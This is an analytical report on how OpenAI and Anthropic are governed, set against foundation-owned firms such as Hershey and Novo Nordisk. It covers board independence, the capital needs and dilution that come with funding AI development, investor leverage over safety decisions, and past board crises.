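American law on private foundations is designed mainly to stop large donors from using a charity to control a business. Eldar and Ørberg think the law targets the wrong people. A donor who owns no part of the company usually wants the charity to do its work, and may watch it more closely than anyone else. They see nothing wrong with a donor like Elon Musk, who gave to OpenAI early on, sitting on the nonprofit's board, where his experience might help. But if he had also invested in OpenAI's for-profit company,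 he would have had a reason to run the nonprofit for the company's benefit and his own.

Outside investors can gain influence by donating to the nonprofit or by supplying capital the company cannot do without. Those who supply such capital don't need a seat on any board to have influence. Eldar and Ørberg blame Microsoft's influence for the defeat of OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 and concede that the board's formal independence did not protect it.

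They would therefore combine several rules:

- Nonprofits would disclose who else has invested in the companies they control.
- Nobody on the nonprofit's board could have ties to people or firms with a financial stake in the company.
- A company under the income model would have a duty to pay its nonprofit owner reasonable dividends.
- Under the mission model, the nonprofit would report how the company pursues its social goal. A public authority could investigate and, subject to review by a court, remove a board that consistently refused to use its votes for the mission.

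No country yet requires this kind of disclosure or independence, according to Eldar and Ørberg.

Anthropic's trustees would probably pass the independence test. The test would not cover its founders because they do not sit on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they own shares and can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

The most obvious weakness at OpenAI is that directors can sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. A rule against investors could leave this overlap untouched, because these directors need not own any shares. Hansmann and Thomsen's idea of managerial distance addresses the overlap better. The Foundation also has its own stake, so even directors with no money in OpenAI are responsible for a charity that grows richer as the share price rises.

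### What the older charters protect

Milton and Catherine Hershey set up their trust in 1909 to found and endow a school in perpetuity. Eldar and Ørberg list no social mission for the Hershey chocolate company, Bosch or Novo Nordisk. Trustees of such companies can tell fairly easily whether they are succeeding. In 2013 the Milton Hershey School housed and taught more than 1,800 children. In 2024 the Novo Nordisk Foundation received about $0.8 billion in dividends from its companies and other investments and made about $1.2 billion in grants.

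The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* lists four purposes. The first is to provide a "stable basis" for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and of Novonesis, a biotechnology company. Medical research and other charitable work come after that. The foundation's board must prevent any sale of the high-vote A shares that give the foundation control.

The board may give up control only through a step, such as a share issue or merger by one of the companies, that it considers necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board and the Danish foundation authority must agree, and the foundation must still try to keep material influence. The OpenAI Foundation has more freedom, since it can consent to a change of control after notifying California's attorney general.

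Novo's duty to its companies is still to keep them stable and competitive. It doesn't require the foundation's directors to hold back a profitable product that might harm people. The exception would also suit an AI developer badly, because Novo's charter allows the foundation to give up control when a company urgently needs money to keep up with its rivals, which is when the company is under the most pressure to compromise on safety.

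The exception at Hershey came from Pennsylvania's attorney general, who went to court when the trustees tried to sell the company in 2002. The trust existed for the school, but the attorney general defended a wider public interest, arguing that a sale could devastate the town, where about 6,200 people worked for Hershey. In a newsletter post on enterprise foundations, Darryll Jones connects this to OpenAI, writing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could in theory force the OpenAI Foundation to put public benefit ahead of profit.

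The Scott Trust's purpose comes closest to that of an AI developer's controlling body. Its core purpose is to secure the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity, free from commercial or political interference (Scott Trust, 2025). The trust would have failed if the Guardian let advertisers shape its coverage, even if the paper earned more by doing so. Eldar and Ørberg do not classify the Guardian, but they name ethical standards in journalism as the kind of public good that a nonprofit can protect by controlling a company.

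The Scott Trust has an easier job than OpenAI's or Anthropic's controlling body. It has no outside shareholders to satisfy, and it owns a separate endowment that exists, according to Guardian Media Group's *Annual Report* (2025), to generate returns that secure the Guardian's future. The sums are also small. The Guardian's revenue reached a record £282 million in the year to March 2026, according to *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation* (Ponsford, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI were worth several hundred times as much at the end of 2025.

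Editorial independence is also easier to observe. Journalists usually know when an owner has interfered with a story, and readers can compare the Guardian's coverage with that of other newspapers. Outsiders have no comparable way to find out whether an AI developer shortened its safety tests before releasing a model.

### Hershey's agreements with the attorney general

In 2006 the Hershey Trust Company, which manages the school's money, bought a loss-making golf course from local business executives, doctors and lawyers for $12 million. The charity then built a $5 million clubhouse there with a bar and restaurant. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey Trust probe* (2013), the purchase price was two to three times the value in an appraisal the trust company had commissioned. The school said it needed "buffer land" around new student homes. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former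 chairman of the charity, had earned about $500,000 a year from three paid board seats in the Hershey organisation.

Pennsylvania's attorney general began an investigation in 2010 and closed it in 2013 without finding enough evidence of a breach of duty. The Hershey Trust Company (2013) quoted the attorney general's conclusion that the price was consistent with fair market value. The trust company and the school still agreed to new rules. The attorney general's office later investigated whether they had followed those rules, which led to another agreement in 2016. FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016) reports the terms.

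| Problem | 2013 agreement | 2016 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $30,000 a year, plus $4,500 for each board session of more than four hours | $110,000 a year, or at most $80,000 for anyone also on one of the two Hershey companies' boards |
| Tenure | No limit reported | Ten years, with a possible extension of up to one year |
| Conflicts of interest | Nobody may sit on all three paying boards | The ban continues, with a clearer conflict-of-interest policy |
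| Land purchases | A month's notice to the attorney general of deals above $250,000 | The notice rule continues |
| Choice of board members | Best efforts to recruit experts on children at risk and residential education | The same, plus 30 days' notice to the attorney general of each candidate |

The second agreement also required five members to leave, half the board according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. Its pay terms look more generous than those of the first agreement, in 2013, under which an ordinary member would have had to attend about 18 long sessions in a year to earn $110,000.

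Critics doubted that either agreement would change much. An opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *New PA Attorney General Must Put an End to Hershey Trust Scandals*, dismissed the 2013 agreement as having "no teeth". Others complained that questionable spending had continued after the 2003 and 2013 agreements, according to the Chronicle's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016). The critics had some grounds for doubt, since the 2013 agreement was already the third in 11 years. Still, the attorney general eventually replaced half the board, which nobody could have done to a self-electing board without outside supervision.

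All these rules protect the charity's money from the people who manage it. They do not concern how Hershey makes or sells chocolate, and the attorney general stressed that the 2016 investigation had nothing to do with the chocolate company. Compliance with most of them can be checked against a simple measure, such as a number of years, a salary or a count of board seats. The golf course purchase was harder to judge, because people disagreed about whether the trust had overpaid even though there was a professional appraisal.

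A board deciding whether an AI model is safe to release must rely on test results rather than an appraisal. The tests may have missed a dangerous ability, and the board needs members or staff who can interpret the results. A director with modest pay, a fixed term and no conflicts of interest could still approve an unsafe model in good faith. The rule on recruiting experts is the most useful of Hershey's reforms for an AI developer, if the experts know about AI safety and the duty is firmer than "best efforts".

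### OpenAI's move towards the income model

Eldar and Ørberg placed OpenAI firmly in the mission model before its October 2025 restructuring, which they think moved it towards the income model. The restructuring ended the profit caps, gave the Foundation its stake, and shifted the Foundation's attention to spending profits on health, disease research and protection against AI's risks. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has defended the arrangement by saying that the company's success will make the Foundation's stake worth more and so pay for more charity.

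This describes the flow of money well, but it leaves out that the mission still has priority on safety and security. OpenAI is more accurately called a hybrid, a category that Eldar and Ørberg allow for. Their main example is the clothing company Patagonia, where a trust holds the votes and guards the company's environmental standards while a separate nonprofit receives nearly all the profits. The OpenAI Foundation does both jobs, so when its directors consider delaying a model, they are also considering delaying the income that will fund their grants.

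A hybrid has the risks of both models, since the company could drift from its mission and the money could fail to reach the public. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the 5% minimum payout for private foundations, which would be $6.5 billion a year on $130 billion. In December 2025 it announced grants of $40.5 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). It has pledged $25 billion in total, but OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle a timetable. In the Foundation's defence, most of its wealth was in OpenAI shares rather than cash.

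### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic was in a standoff with the Pentagon over defence work, while OpenAI negotiated with it over safety constraints. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Eldar and Ørberg explained the difference by the companies' design, whereas most people explained it by their values. They argued that OpenAI can present a military contract as an investment whose returns will help to cure diseases, but Anthropic has no charitable parent to receive its profits, so it has to justify the same contract by its mission of developing AI safely.

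The Bloomberg Law op-ed identifies advantages in OpenAI's position. The Foundation and the investors both gain when the company earns more, which reduces conflict between them and should make it easier to sell shares to the public. Anthropic risks losing revenue and influence each time it turns down government work. Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations*, a summary from Ørberg's own university, concludes that foundation ownership can provide both control over the mission and flexibility. This is more positive than the op-ed, which describes a trade-off in which OpenAI gained flexibility by building commercial aims into its structure, while Anthropic kept a stronger focus on safety but accepted disadvantages in return.

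This flexibility is mostly a weakness in a controlling body that is supposed to restrain a company. Almost any profitable contract could help pay for medical research, so the argument gives directors no reason to refuse one. Eldar and Ørberg acknowledge that few clear legal rules specify how OpenAI's nonprofit must balance safety against income. The Foundation's board could still rely on the mission to refuse a contract, but refusing would go against the Foundation's financial interest.

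The article's explanation of Anthropic's conduct is harder to accept. It cites nothing that the LTBT or its chosen directors did during the dispute. Anthropic's managers may have acted on their own convictions, or to protect the company's reputation with customers and staff. A single dispute involving two companies is not enough evidence to separate these motives from the effect of the structure. The article also appeared seven months before Anthropic's listing, when the rules for overriding the trustees were different.

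### The comparison with Novo's board

The Chronicle reports that critics of OpenAI compare it unfavourably with Europe's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which they say has a fully independent board, established habits of transparency, and large, predictable grants. They doubt that nearly the same group of people can run a charity and maximise a company's profits.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has ties to the companies it controls, so calling it "fully independent" goes too far. Employees elect three of its ten board members, and its charter lets staff of its subsidiaries take part in those elections. Eldar and Ørberg note that former Novo Nordisk executives also sit on the board. The charter also tells the board to seek seats for its own members at Novo Holdings, the company through which the foundation holds its shares. But the critics are right on one important legal point, which is that Danish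 authorities supervise the foundation's payouts, while OpenAI's Foundation has no minimum payout to meet.

The critics do not mention another strength of Novo's board, which is its expertise. At least two members must have a medical or scientific background, and Eldar and Ørberg believe that the foundation's medical expertise gave it the confidence to back the risky research behind Ozempic. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano bring comparable knowledge of AI to the OpenAI Foundation, but they have only two of the full board's eleven votes.

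## Raising capital on the scale AI development needs

A company can pay for growth with its profits, by borrowing, or by selling new shares. Foundation-owned companies rely mostly on profits, because a foundation that wants to keep control hesitates to take on heavy debt or bring in more shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have grown that way. Each raised more than $100 billion from investors in 2026, and each has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to the companies that supply its computing power.

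### Growth from retained profits

A company that funds its own growth can expand only as fast as its profits allow. The foundation-owned companies in Schröder and Thomsen's sample earned an average of 12.1% a year on their assets. Ignoring tax and interest, a company that earned this return and paid out a third of it could grow its assets by about 8% a year without outside money.

Borrowing lets a company fund more assets from the same retained profit, but foundation-owned companies borrow less than others. At the debt levels that Thomsen and colleagues found in Denmark, 100 kroner of retained profit supports about 192 kroner of assets in a foundation-owned company and 238 kroner in another company. Lower debt makes a bad year easier to withstand, and it probably helps to explain why the Danish foundation-owned companies grew more slowly than their rivals.

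Foundations also need some of the profit. Eldar and Ørberg compare a foundation that controls a company for income to a family living off its business. Both want steady long-term earnings but also need cash every year, so they may prefer a dividend now to reinvestment. A nonprofit that controls a company to influence its conduct can leave all the profit in the business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has an advantage here over Hershey's trustees because it doesn't have a school to fund.

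But OpenAI had no profits to reinvest. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

Anthropic has also grown much faster than Danish foundation-owned companies. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At the 4.8% a year that Børsting and colleagues found among the Danish companies, the same increase would take more than 50 years.

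### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend, and what they have promised to spend

Published figures for the two companies' finances differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because they measure different things.

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, and $40 billion more in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% higher than OpenAI had forecast. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its operations produced $3.93 billion, and it spent $482 million on equipment and other capital goods, according to the prospectus figures reported in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

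An operating loss includes some non-cash costs, such as shares given to staff. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of about $13.5 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

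A net loss can be a poor guide to how much money a company needs. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, even though it was taking in cash. Most of the loss came from notes it had issued that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules counted that increase as a loss.

Commitments are promises to pay in future, and estimates of Anthropic's range from $417 billion to $895 billion:

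- The lowest figure, from Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, covers future leases of computing and infrastructure.
- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with leases of chips.
- Tully adds up seven infrastructure contracts to get $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion.
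- The highest figure, $895.4 billion, comes from Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November and includes deals it signed after the end of September.

Anthropic will pay most of this over many years. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion, or 8% of the largest total, falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

In July, OpenAI had more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. It planned to spend more than it had committed. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing in February, and that a presentation put the bill at $856 billion by July.

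| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash flow after capital spending | Expected outflow of $45 billion in 2026 | Inflow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Main fundraising in 2026 | $122 billion in March, and $11 billion by early November | $65 billion in May, and about $117 billion from the listing after costs |
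| Future commitments | More than $665 billion (July) | About $895 billion (November) |

The companies have made promises of a similar size, but only OpenAI currently depends on investors to cover its running costs. The July presentation forecast a cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If OpenAI receives all of the $122 billion from March and completes the $20 billion round it began in the autumn, it will still have to find about $136 billion, less any cash it held at the start of 2026. Since its forecast for 2026 was much too low, the real gap may be larger.

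### What new shares do to control

When a company sells new shares, every existing owner's percentage falls unless they buy enough of the new shares. If the new investors get 10%, each existing owner keeps 90% of their previous stake. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.4% after one such sale, 21.1% after two and about 19% after three (0.26 × 0.9³ = 0.19).

Sales of that size are realistic. If OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the new investors would get just under 10% of the company. Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it raised roughly $118 billion before costs, about 8% of its $1.5 trillion valuation.

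A foundation can keep its percentage of a company by buying that same percentage of each new share issue. Holding 26% through OpenAI's March round would have cost the OpenAI Foundation about $32 billion, more than the $25 billion it has pledged in grants. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it would have had to borrow the money or sell some of those shares, which would have reduced its stake.

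Shares with extra votes are the usual solution. Suppose a foundation owns a fraction *a* of a company's capital through shares with *m* votes each, and all other shares have one vote. The foundation's portion of the votes is then:

*ma* / (*ma* + 1 − *a*)

The foundation has a majority of the votes when *ma* is greater than 1 − *a*, or when *a* is greater than 1/(*m* + 1). With ten votes per share, it keeps that majority as long as it owns more than one eleventh of the capital, or about 9.1%.

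| Foundation's share of capital | Votes if all shares have one vote | Votes if the foundation's shares have ten |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 28% | 80% |
| 26% | 26% | 78% |
| 19% | 19% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 9% | 9% | Just under 50% |

A foundation that started with 26% of a company in ten-vote shares would keep its voting majority through nine sales of new shares, each for 10% of the company, and lose it at the tenth. Few companies would sell that many new shares, so a European foundation with this arrangement can raise a great deal of capital before it loses control.

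The OpenAI Foundation and the LTBT have even stronger protection, since their rights to choose directors do not depend on owning any capital.

Dilution would make it only slightly easier for OpenAI Group's other shareholders to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 19%, a removal would still need the support of about 82% of the other shares, down from 90%.

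### Foundations that needed more money

A foundation can give up a company for lack of money even if nobody can outvote it. Extra votes per share would not have helped the Wellcome Trust, which sold its shares to Glaxo because it struggled to fund both its grants and its drug company.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation kept control under similar pressure, but its charter contains an exception under which a severe need for capital could still justify giving up control.

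The two cases suggest that the voting formula covers only part of the risk. A foundation that cannot find money elsewhere may choose to sell, or accept an investor's terms while keeping all its votes. AI developers face this choice more often than most companies because they raise money more frequently.

### OpenAI's dependence on its next investors

In September 2026 OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Demand fell short, so OpenAI reduced its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors paid in $11 billion on 6 November. In early December OpenAI was still trying to raise the rest and had given investors more time.

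The round barely affects ownership. Selling $20 billion of shares at that valuation gives new investors 1.6% of OpenAI and would reduce a 26% stake to 25.6%. But the $10 billion that OpenAI dropped from its target would have covered nearly 12 weeks of its 2026 cash burn. The valuation is also $150 billion lower, which reduces the value of the Foundation's 26% stake by $39 billion.

OpenAI can probably wait to raise more money, because the $122 billion it raised in March would cover more than two and a half years of cash burn at the 2026 rate, if investors have paid all of it. However, borrowing is expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion. The reports, which concern the price and size of the round, are good evidence that investors can withhold money, but they do not show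 that investors asked for faster releases or weaker safety rules.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of its 2025 funding for OpenAI conditional on the company completing its restructuring. OpenAI had already proposed a restructuring in December 2024, but the condition made it more expensive to abandon the plan if regulators or critics objected.

OpenAI's old structure capped investors' profits, which gave them a reason to want it gone. Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, expect most of their investments to fail and rely on very large profits from a few successes to make up for the losses. The restructuring removed the caps.

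SoftBank's condition put pressure on the nonprofit's directors while they were negotiating over the nonprofit's control. Most of the opposing pressure came from public officials. The attorneys general insisted on preserving the nonprofit's formal control, and the nonprofit kept it. A controlling body without a strong outside supervisor might have got worse terms.

### Weiss's argument about start-up finance

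Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, doubts that formal powers are enough to protect a company's mission. He uses the term "Alignment Stewards" for people without a financial interest, such as the LTBT's trustees, who receive control of an AI company on the public's behalf. He argues that they can hold all the formal power and still have to give way to whoever supplies something essential to the company.

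In an ordinary start-up, founders begin with full control and lose it gradually. The lead investor in each large round usually gets a board seat, and the founders' share of the votes shrinks as the company issues more shares. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, by contrast, raising more money could strengthen the company's trustees, at least on paper, by increasing the number of directors they elected.

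But investors also get power from paying in stages. Venture capital funds rarely give a start-up all the money it will need at once, so the company depends on them more as its cash runs down. William Sahlman, whose work Weiss cites, called staged funding "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist".

An investor can make its next payment conditional on a change of strategy, such as releasing a product earlier. The company can look for money elsewhere, but even a mild refusal gives the investor leverage, because other investors may wonder why those who know the company best won't pay.

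To illustrate the problem, Weiss describes a company whose steward cares only about the good of society. Its product has a net value to society of *V*, which may be positive or negative. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product somewhat less profitable. The only investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, the value is zero.

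| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Without the threat | With the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | The steward does not release the product | The steward refuses and the company closes | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | The steward adds the feature and releases the product | The steward refuses and the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | The steward adds the feature and releases the product | The steward releases the product without the feature | 10 |

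In the last case the steward has a good reason to give in, because a useful product without the feature is better than no product. Weiss concludes that a steward's honesty and independence do not remove the investor's leverage. A steward who always minimised risk could resist the investor, but would also block products that do more good than harm.

In the example, the steward still refuses to release any product it knows would do more harm than good, whatever the investor threatens. This protects the public from the worst dangers, unless the steward misjudges the product, perhaps because the company has not finished testing it. An investor who insists on immediate release makes that mistake more likely.

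Weiss also favours the investor by assuming that the investor loses nothing by closing the company. Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI was worth about $135 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a threat from Microsoft to close the company would have been hard to believe. Large investors are more likely to offer less money, delay a payment or demand a lower price, as OpenAI's autumn round suggests.

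The second is that no other investor will help. Suppose instead that the steward has a probability *p* of finding new funding in time to add the safety feature. Refusing is then worth *p*(*V* + 10) on average, while giving in is worth *V*. For a product with a positive value, the steward should refuse if:

*p* > *V* / (*V* + 10)

Refusing is justified at a chance better than one in three if *V* is 5, but the chance must be better than nine in ten if *V* is 90. A steward who believes the company's technology will do enormous good therefore has the weakest reason to risk the company over a single safety feature. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the potential benefits of AI as very large, which makes secure funding especially important to them.

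Weiss also objects that these structures may deter the investors and staff a company needs. OpenAI and Anthropic are poor evidence for this, since each raised more than $100 billion in 2026 with a mission-minded body choosing most or all of its directors. Weiss accepts that a few start-ups with unusual bargaining power can withstand these drawbacks. Anthropic has had such power from the beginning, raising $124 million in its first major round in 2021, when the median for such rounds was $11 million.

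### How much protection Anthropic's cash provides

Anthropic now looks quite different from the start-up in Weiss's example. Before its listing, it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments according to Tully, or $131 billion according to Mowshowitz. Adding the $117 billion from the listing to the lower estimate gives roughly $240 billion, ignoring any other change in its cash since that estimate. That would pay the $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year more than three times over, even with no revenue.

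The listing also makes it harder for any one investor to threaten the company. Anthropic already has the money, and shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares but cannot ask Anthropic for the money back. If Anthropic needs more, it can offer new shares to many buyers. In the formula above, *p* is close to 1 for now, so the LTBT's directors could refuse almost any single investor's demand without endangering the company.

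This independence may not last, because Anthropic's costs are much more certain than its income. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The commitments due within a year, which don't include staff pay, slightly exceed four times its third-quarter revenue, or about $68 billion.

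Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This creates pressure to release new models even if no investor demands it. A director who wants to delay a model must consider whether customers will move to a competitor while Anthropic keeps paying for computing power it cannot cancel.

Public shareholders can add to that pressure by selling. Anthropic's market value fell from $1.5 trillion at the listing to $1.4 trillion within two weeks, according to Dina. A falling share price makes the next share sale more expensive and reduces the value of employees' stock, though it takes no cash from the company. Some shareholders also supply Anthropic's chips and cloud computing, which gives them leverage that ordinary investors lack.

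Even so, Anthropic's $240 billion in reserves would last three years if a delayed model left the company short by $20 billion every quarter. The LTBT's directors could therefore hold back a model for several months to finish safety tests without asking anyone for money. OpenAI's directors would have less room to do the same, because their company was already burning an average of about $11 billion a quarter in 2026.

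## How quickly boards had to act in past crises

Anthropic has enough cash to hold back a model for months, but in a crisis other people can force a board to decide within weeks, days or hours. Three earlier cases show this. In 2002 the Hershey Trust tried to sell the chocolate company. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In late 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board. Each body had the formal power to act, but only the Novo Nordisk Foundation got what it wanted.

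| Days after the news broke | Hershey, 2002 | OpenAI, 2023 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The attorney general's office urges the trust to diversify | 16 November: the board votes to dismiss Altman | The foundation's chair joins the company's board as an observer |
| 0 | 25 July: a newspaper reports the planned sale | 17 November: the board announces the dismissal | 21 October: the company calls a shareholders' meeting to elect new directors |
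| 4 | 29 July: opponents begin to organise | 21 November: the board agrees to rehire Altman | – |
| 13 | 7 August: the trustees decide to continue | – | – |
| 24 | – | – | 14 November: shareholders elect the new directors |
| 29 | 23 August: the attorney general asks for an injunction | – | – |
| 41 | 4 September: the court grants it | – | – |
| 54 | 17 September: the trustees reject all bids | – | – |

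### Hershey's attempted sale

The Hershey trustees wanted to sell the company because the school depended so heavily on it. Their investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's. The trustees had voting control of the company, and the trust's deed gave them full power over its investments.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, had already offered the trustees other ways to diversify. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had also urged them to diversify but had not recommended a sale. The public first learned of the plan from the Wall Street Journal on 25 July 2002, and the news surprised both stock analysts and the town.

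Residents, former trustees and the school's alumni opposed the sale, fearing that a buyer would close the local factories. Fisher was running for governor, and both he and his opponent opposed it too. He met several trustees on 6 August to propose alternatives. They spent the next day discussing his proposals but decided to go ahead with the sale, so he went to court.

Fisher asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until a court has decided the case. He argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, and that trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the deed named only the school as a beneficiary and did not require them to keep the chocolate company or protect local jobs.

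The judge granted the injunction on 4 September, a day after the hearing. He thought a buyer would probably cut jobs and close duplicate plants to recover what it had paid. He also saw no urgency, since the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls Fisher's argument novel and the way he and the courts handled the case outrageous. Legal experts expected an appeal court to overturn the injunction, but the court upheld it four to one, under a test that required only some reasonable grounds.

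On 17 September the trustees met for ten hours to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion. The trustees voted ten to seven to reject both. By then their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. The appeal ruling came the day after the vote, too late to affect it.

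In November Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Pennsylvania also changed its law. Trustees who want to sell a controlling stake of this kind must now notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary.

### What the failed sale cost

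Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of stopping the sale with an event study, a standard method for measuring how a piece of news changed a company's value. They looked at how Hershey's shares had moved with the American stock market over the previous 100 trading days. This gave them an expected return for each later day:

expected return = *c* + *b* × market return

Here *c* is a constant, and *b* measures how strongly Hershey's shares usually moved with the market. The abnormal return, the part that market movements do not explain, is the actual return minus the expected return.

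On 25 July Hershey's shares rose 25.3%, from $62.50 to $78.30. The formula predicted a fall of 0.2% that day, so the abnormal return was 25.5%. It was −4.7% on the day of the injunction and almost −12% on 18 September, after the trustees gave up. The July rise is very unlikely to have been chance, since it was more than 21 times the standard deviation of Hershey's earlier abnormal returns, and no competitor in the sample had a move of even nine times its own standard deviation.

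Klick and Sitkoff multiplied 25.5% by Hershey's market value of $10.7 billion and concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million belonging to the trust. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the 25.5% is a gain on Hershey's value the day before its shares rose, about $8.5 billion, and the $10.7 billion is its value afterward. Using the lower value, the loss is about $2.2 billion, of which the trust's part is just under $700 million.

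The study criticizes both the trustees and the attorney general. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the prospect of a new owner should not have raised the share price so much if the trustees had been supervising Hershey's managers well. Fisher then made the school keep an asset that was worth more to someone else, even though his own lawyers conceded that diversifying the trust would be desirable. Klick and Sitkoff put the trust's loss at about $62,000 for each Hershey employee and doubt that the benefit to the town was worth it. Fisher also had a political motive. He ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election.

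The evidence is strong that the school lost money but weaker that society did, because share prices do not measure costs to anyone except shareholders. Part of the rise in the share price may have reflected savings from a buyer dismissing workers, as the judge expected, and part may have come from hopes that a buyer would overpay. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trust could have collected the money whatever its source. That is true, but it shows only that the school lost money, not that society did.

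If an attorney general stopped the OpenAI Foundation from approving a profitable change of control, OpenAI's value would probably fall, as Hershey's did. The fall would measure the financial loss to investors and to the Foundation's grants, but it would not show whether the public was safer.

### OpenAI's dismissal and rehiring of Altman

OpenAI's crisis lasted less than a tenth as long. The board announced on 17 November 2023 that it had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors objected immediately. Most of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. On 21 November the board agreed to take both men back, and most of the directors who had removed Altman left.

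Some news reports say Altman returned after four days, and others say five. The difference seems to depend on whether they count from the announcement or from the board's vote the day before.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman but acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, carrying out a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to its concerns. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

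The review found that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the board had broken down, not because of worries about product safety and security, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to customers and business partners. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the cause as "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024). He added that the former directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed.

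Taylor's description looks too mild in light of testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

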